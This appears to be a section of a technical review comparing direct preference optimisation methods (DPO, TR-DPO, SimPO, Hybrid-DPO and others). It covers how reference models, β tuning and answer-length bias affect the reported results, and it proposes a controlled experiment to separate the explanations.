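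## Where the views conflict and what the comparisons show

Most of the evidence comes from researchers who tested their own method against DPO. These tests can show that a method beats one version of DPO, but rarely why. A few experiments address the disputes more directly. The first dispute is whether a moving reference does anything that a smaller β would not.

### Is updating the reference more than weakening it?

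If training solved every round exactly, N rounds at β would produce the same policy as one round at β/N. Models trained with TR-DPO and DPO would then write equally good answers at the same distance from the original fine-tuned model. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this with Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues. They trained models with a frozen reference, with soft updates (α = 0.6) and with a refresh every 512 steps, each at several values of β. GPT-4 scored the models' answers to 150 provocative prompts from 1 to 10 on coherence, correctness, detail, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the team plotted the average score against the KL divergence from the original fine-tuned model.

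The methods scored about the same while the trained models were close to the starting model. As the models moved further away, DPO's scores began to fall, while models trained with an updated reference were still improving and reached a higher peak. The higher peak is the more important result, because people choosing a model care more about its best answers than its distance from an older model.

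DPO at β = 0.01 and TR-DPO at β = 0.03 ended at the same KL divergence, but TR-DPO's answers scored clearly higher. The run had about 1,256 steps, so refreshing the reference every 512 steps gives three rounds, and the β/N rule gives 0.03/3 = 0.01. The rule therefore predicts the KL divergence correctly but not the quality. The KL match may be a coincidence, because the soft-update version has no separate rounds and also matched at β = 0.03. Still, these curves are the best evidence that updating the reference does more than weaken it.

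The comparisons are less informative about the cause. Every run lasted one epoch, and only β was varied to change how far DPO moved from the reference policy. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues had found that weakly restrained DPO often peaks after a quarter of an epoch and then deteriorates, so DPO should do badly after a full epoch at β = 0.01. An earlier checkpoint or a lower learning rate might have given better answers at the same KL divergence.

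Another odd result is that β clearly mattered in the runs with soft updates. These updates keep every pair's weight near one half, so changing β should only rescale the gradient, and the Adam optimiser largely cancels such rescaling.

At the matched distance, TR-DPO gave both the chosen and the rejected answers a higher probability than DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues infer that less probability had moved to answers outside the data. That inference depends on the order of the arguments in the KL divergence. If the reference comes first, as in the paper's formula, two policies at the same distance must lower the probability of the reference's answers equally on average. The difference between the methods would then only reflect how the dataset's answers differ from the reference's. If the policy comes first, the difference gives some information about where the probability went.

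A higher average score could also mean fewer refusals, because GPT-4 was told to ignore ethics in every score except harmlessness. An answer that fully helps with a harmful request might get four 8s and a 2, for an average of 6.8, while a short refusal might get 8, 8, 2, 3 and 10, for an average of 6.2. But the updated models also improved on harmlessness in a separate comparison at β = 0.05, so fewer refusals are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

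Gorbatovski and colleagues also gave the update rates an advantage by choosing ones that had beaten DPO on the same scores. On dialogue, 7 of the 13 rates they tried beat DPO significantly in direct comparisons. On Reddit summaries, only 2 of 12 did, with p-values of 0.0488 and 0.0491. Soft updates with α = 0.8, the value that worked best for the Llama 3 base model, lost to DPO on those summaries by 377 comparisons to 95. The largest reported gains are on Llama 3, for which the researchers give no curves of quality against KL.

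### Is the reference worth keeping?

Yuan and colleagues ran DPO, SimPO, TR-DPO and their own Hybrid-DPO on four models with the same evaluation. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | DPO | SimPO | TR-DPO | Hybrid-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 22.6% | 27.3% | 24.9% | 32.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 35.1% | 38.4% | 36.5% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 24.3% | 30.7% | 31.8% | 34.7% |
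| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.9% | 46.0% | 46.7% | 49.5% |

TR-DPO beats DPO on all four models, by 1.4 to 7.5 points, which is useful support because the group that tested it did not invent it. On Llama 3 Base it leads by 7.5 points, less than the 9.5 that Gorbatovski and colleagues reported. On Llama 3 Instruct it leads by 5.8 points, more than their 2.5 to 3.2. The Mistral gains are small, and the 1.4 points on Mistral Instruct could be noise. The gain here depends more on the model family than on who wrote the training pairs, though a moving reference might be expected to help least when the model wrote its own, as the Instruct models did.

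Dropping the reference, as SimPO does, works about as well as updating it during training, as TR-DPO does. SimPO scores around 2 points higher than TR-DPO on the Mistral models and around 1 point lower on the Llama models. Both beat DPO, which suggests that a fixed reference holds the policy back at these settings, but not that every reference would.

Hybrid-DPO's first place is weak evidence that clipping the reference margin helps, because it was also the only method in the table with a SimPO-trained reference and an added constant margin. In the ablation, the clip accounts for only about half of Hybrid-DPO's lead over DPO. With the clip alone, Llama 3 Base scored 28.8%, below both SimPO and TR-DPO. A fair comparison would also give DPO and TR-DPO the stronger reference.

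The ranking also depends on the test. Across six tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, DPO averaged 0.5 to 1.9 points higher than SimPO on three of the four models. On Mistral Nemo, a 12B model, SimPO beat DPO on length-adjusted AlpacaEval (52.1% to 50.4%) but lost to it on Arena-Hard (33.9% to 35.5%).

A more thoroughly tuned comparison found that using a reference mattered even less. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight losses, including DPO, IPO, Cal-DPO, SimPO and ORPO. They gave every method the same supervised fine-tuning stage, added a β to ORPO, which normally has none, and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method. After tuning, no method did better than DPO, and some did worse. Whether the loss scored answers against a reference or by their own odds,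 as ORPO does, made little difference. It mattered more whether the loss compared the two answers in a pair or scored each one separately.

This comparison is stronger evidence about whether to drop the reference than the four-model table is, because it gives DPO a much better chance. It suggests that neither keeping nor dropping the reference brings a large benefit once everything else is tuned. It doesn't settle the dispute about moving references, because the eight losses did not include TR-DPO, which some of the same researchers had developed.

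### How much depends on tuning

Yuan and colleagues tried four combinations of β (0.01 or 0.1) and learning rate, and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. The study of eight losses tried at least 24. Choosing by loss is also risky when β varies, because β is part of the loss. A relative margin of 50 at β = 0.01 gives a loss of 0.47, while a margin of 9 at β = 0.1 gives 0.34. Choosing by loss would favor the second run even if the first ranked more pairs correctly and produced better answers.

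The problem is worse for TR-DPO. Every refresh returns the loss to 0.69, so if validation uses the current reference, the loss mostly measures how recently the reference changed. The search that Yuan and colleagues describe doesn't cover the update rate either, although Gorbatovski and colleagues found that TR-DPO could win or lose depending on that rate.

DPO's score varies between papers by more than most of the gains in dispute. On Mistral Base, it was 15.1% in the paper that introduced SimPO and 22.6% in the four-model table. On Mistral Instruct, the two scores were 26.8% and 35.1%. Both later scores are higher than SimPO's original scores of 21.5% and 32.1%. SimPO's scores also rose by about 6 points on each model, so better tuning of DPO can't be the main reason for the change. Most of it probably comes from the training set-up or from how the models generated their answers. SimPO's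 lead over DPO fell from 6.4 to 4.7 points on Mistral Base and from 5.3 to 3.3 on Mistral Instruct.

TR-DPO's largest gain is relative to a DPO score of 18.2% taken from the SimPO paper. In the four-model table, DPO scores 24.3% on the same kind of model. Three of the five refresh intervals that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried gave scores no higher than 24.3%. Scores from different set-ups are not strictly comparable, and this also applies to TR-DPO's comparison with the 18.2% baseline.

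Xu and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO, at its default β of 0.1, on mathematics pairs written by an 8B DeepSeek model. SimPO ranked 72.4% of held-out pairs correctly and DPO only 47.0%, a gap they attribute to the reference. DPO's score below 50% suggests that they measured the policy's own ranking. Liu and colleagues raised that kind of accuracy by more than 20 points by lowering β while keeping the reference, so the default β could account for most of the gap.

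*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) reports that lower values of β gave DPO better scores but also a wider spread between runs, and that 0.05 was the best compromise. A smaller β therefore doesn't guarantee a fair baseline, because with only one run per setting, DPO can look better or worse than it usually is. Dividing DPO's log-probabilities by answer length reduced the spread.

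### How much depends on answer length

The claim that references are often pessimistic rests on log-probabilities summed over whole answers. Such sums favour shorter answers, as *REFA* (2024), a paper on training without a reference, also points out.

The effect of length can be separated from the rest. Let L_w and L_l be the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, and a_w and a_l their average log-probabilities per token under the reference. Then

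$$m_{\mathrm{ref}} = (L_w - L_l)\,\frac{a_w + a_l}{2} \;+\; \frac{L_w + L_l}{2}\,(a_w - a_l)$$

The first term comes from the difference in length, and the second from how predictable each token is under the reference. In the earlier example of a 300-token chosen answer and a 200-token rejected one, the margin of −70 splits into −95 for length and +25 for predictability. Even the reference margin of −30 in the other pair may reflect length rather than an error, since the chosen answer would be 30 tokens longer if both answers had an average log-probability of −1 per token.

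Recounting UltraFeedback's pessimistic pairs by the second term alone would show how many reflect more than length. This affects the whole dispute, because a policy can overcome a length-based negative margin by learning to favour longer answers. Clipping the margin, refreshing the reference and lowering β all push the policy harder to favour longer answers.

Subtracting the reference margin doesn't remove the effect of length from DPO either. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a small change in every token's log-probability adds up to more in a longer answer. Suppose the preferred answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 200. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.05, the preferred answer gains 15 and the rejected one gains 10, so the relative margin rises by 5. A drop of 0.05 per token would lower the margin by the same amount. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance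 of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) describes these distortions as overestimated and underestimated rewards. Its remedy, SamPO, compares an equal number of sampled tokens from each answer.

Evidence on these corrections is mixed. *BA-DPO* (2026) tested several of them on MultiPref, a human-labelled dataset. DPO made answers 96 tokens longer than the reference's for a 0.5B model and 68 tokens longer for an 8B model. R-DPO (Park et al., 2024) removed 77% to 89% of the increase, but the policy then leaned towards the shorter answer on held-out pairs. SamPO's answers were even longer than DPO's. For the 8B models, methods with longer answers always scored higher with the automated judge, with scores ranging from 4.9 for the reference to 6.7 for SamPO. These scores can't show whether a correction made the answers better or worse, especially as annotators sometimes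 prefer a longer answer for good reasons.

Longer responses seem to inflate some of the gains reported in the dispute over references. On Mistral Instruct, Hybrid-DPO beat SimPO by 7.9 points in raw win rate but by only 0.5 after adjustment for length. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' results for Llama 3 Instruct, refreshing the reference every 32 steps raised DPO's raw win rate by 9.3 points but its length-adjusted win rate by only 2.5.

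In the four-model table, however, TR-DPO's lead over DPO on Llama 3 Instruct grew from 1.4 points before adjustment to 5.8 after it. Pythia models trained with TR-DPO also generally produced shorter answers than those trained with DPO at the same KL divergence, so a judge's preference for long answers can't explain TR-DPO's higher scores there.

Adjusting the win rate for length doesn't remove the other weaknesses of an automated judge. GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback, wrote the baseline answers for AlpacaEval 2, and judged the results. A method may therefore score well by learning GPT-4's scoring patterns. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are inconsistent and favor their own outputs. They also cite a rank correlation of 0.98 between the length-adjusted scores and human votes on Chatbot Arena. This correlation supports large differences between unrelated models better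 than it supports a 2-point difference between two versions of the same model.

Most of these comparisons use models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for larger models. A larger model may need a different β, so the ranking of methods could change with size even if the mechanisms stay the same.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

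No experiment described so far varies β, the refresh schedule and the source of the pairs independently. Such an experiment could start from a single fine-tuned 8B model and use six values of β, from 0.3 down to 0.001. The reference would stay frozen, be refreshed four times during the run, or be refreshed every 32 steps. The pairs would either stay fixed or be sampled from the current policy at regular intervals. This gives 36 combinations, or 108 runs with three seeds each.

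The starting model should write the fixed pairs, and one preference model should label both the fixed and the fresh pairs. Otherwise fresh pairs could give better results because a stronger model wrote them or a better judge labelled them. The policy should write new pairs equally often under every refresh schedule. It is especially important to test fresh pairs with the original reference, a combination missing from Fu and Xue's test of iterative DPO.

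| Explanation | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Updating only weakens the reference | With fixed pairs, all refresh schedules give the same quality at the same KL |
| An old reference does harm in itself | Updating gives better answers at the same KL, with both fixed and fresh pairs |
| The fixed data do the harm | Fresh pairs give better answers under every schedule, and updating adds little |
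| People chose β badly | With fixed pairs and a frozen reference, the best β does as well as any other combination |

More than one explanation could be partly right. For example, updating the reference might help only with fresh pairs, because those pairs don't start at a relative margin of zero when the reference is old. Further runs with every reference margin set to zero would test whether the reference is worth keeping.

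Every run should measure its distance from the original model, not from its latest reference, and on answers that the policy itself writes:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i \mid x_i)}, \qquad y_i \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)$$

If the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 20 across answers, its mean over 1,000 answers has a standard error of about 0.6, which is small enough to distinguish runs that differ by several units. Measuring checkpoints throughout each run would also show whether stopping DPO early works as well as updating its reference.

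Measuring calibration requires held-out pairs with several human labels each, so that the share of people who prefer an answer is known. If the reference moves during training, the predicted preference also depends on which reference is used. Suppose 88.1% of people prefer the chosen answer, and three exact rounds at β = 0.1 have raised its margin by 60. At the same β, the predicted preference is 99.8% when measured from the original reference and 50% when measured from a reference that now matches the policy. Neither figure is a good measure of what the policy has learned. It would be fairer to measure every margin from the original model, fit one scaling constant per run on half of the held-out pairs, and compute the calibration error on the other half.

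Human judges should compare the best runs, and the evaluation should also include tests with checkable answers and report answer length for every run. The training is feasible. Yuan and colleagues needed about 7 hours to train Llama 3 8B with DPO on UltraFeedback, so 108 runs would take about a month on a machine like theirs, plus the time to generate and label new answers.
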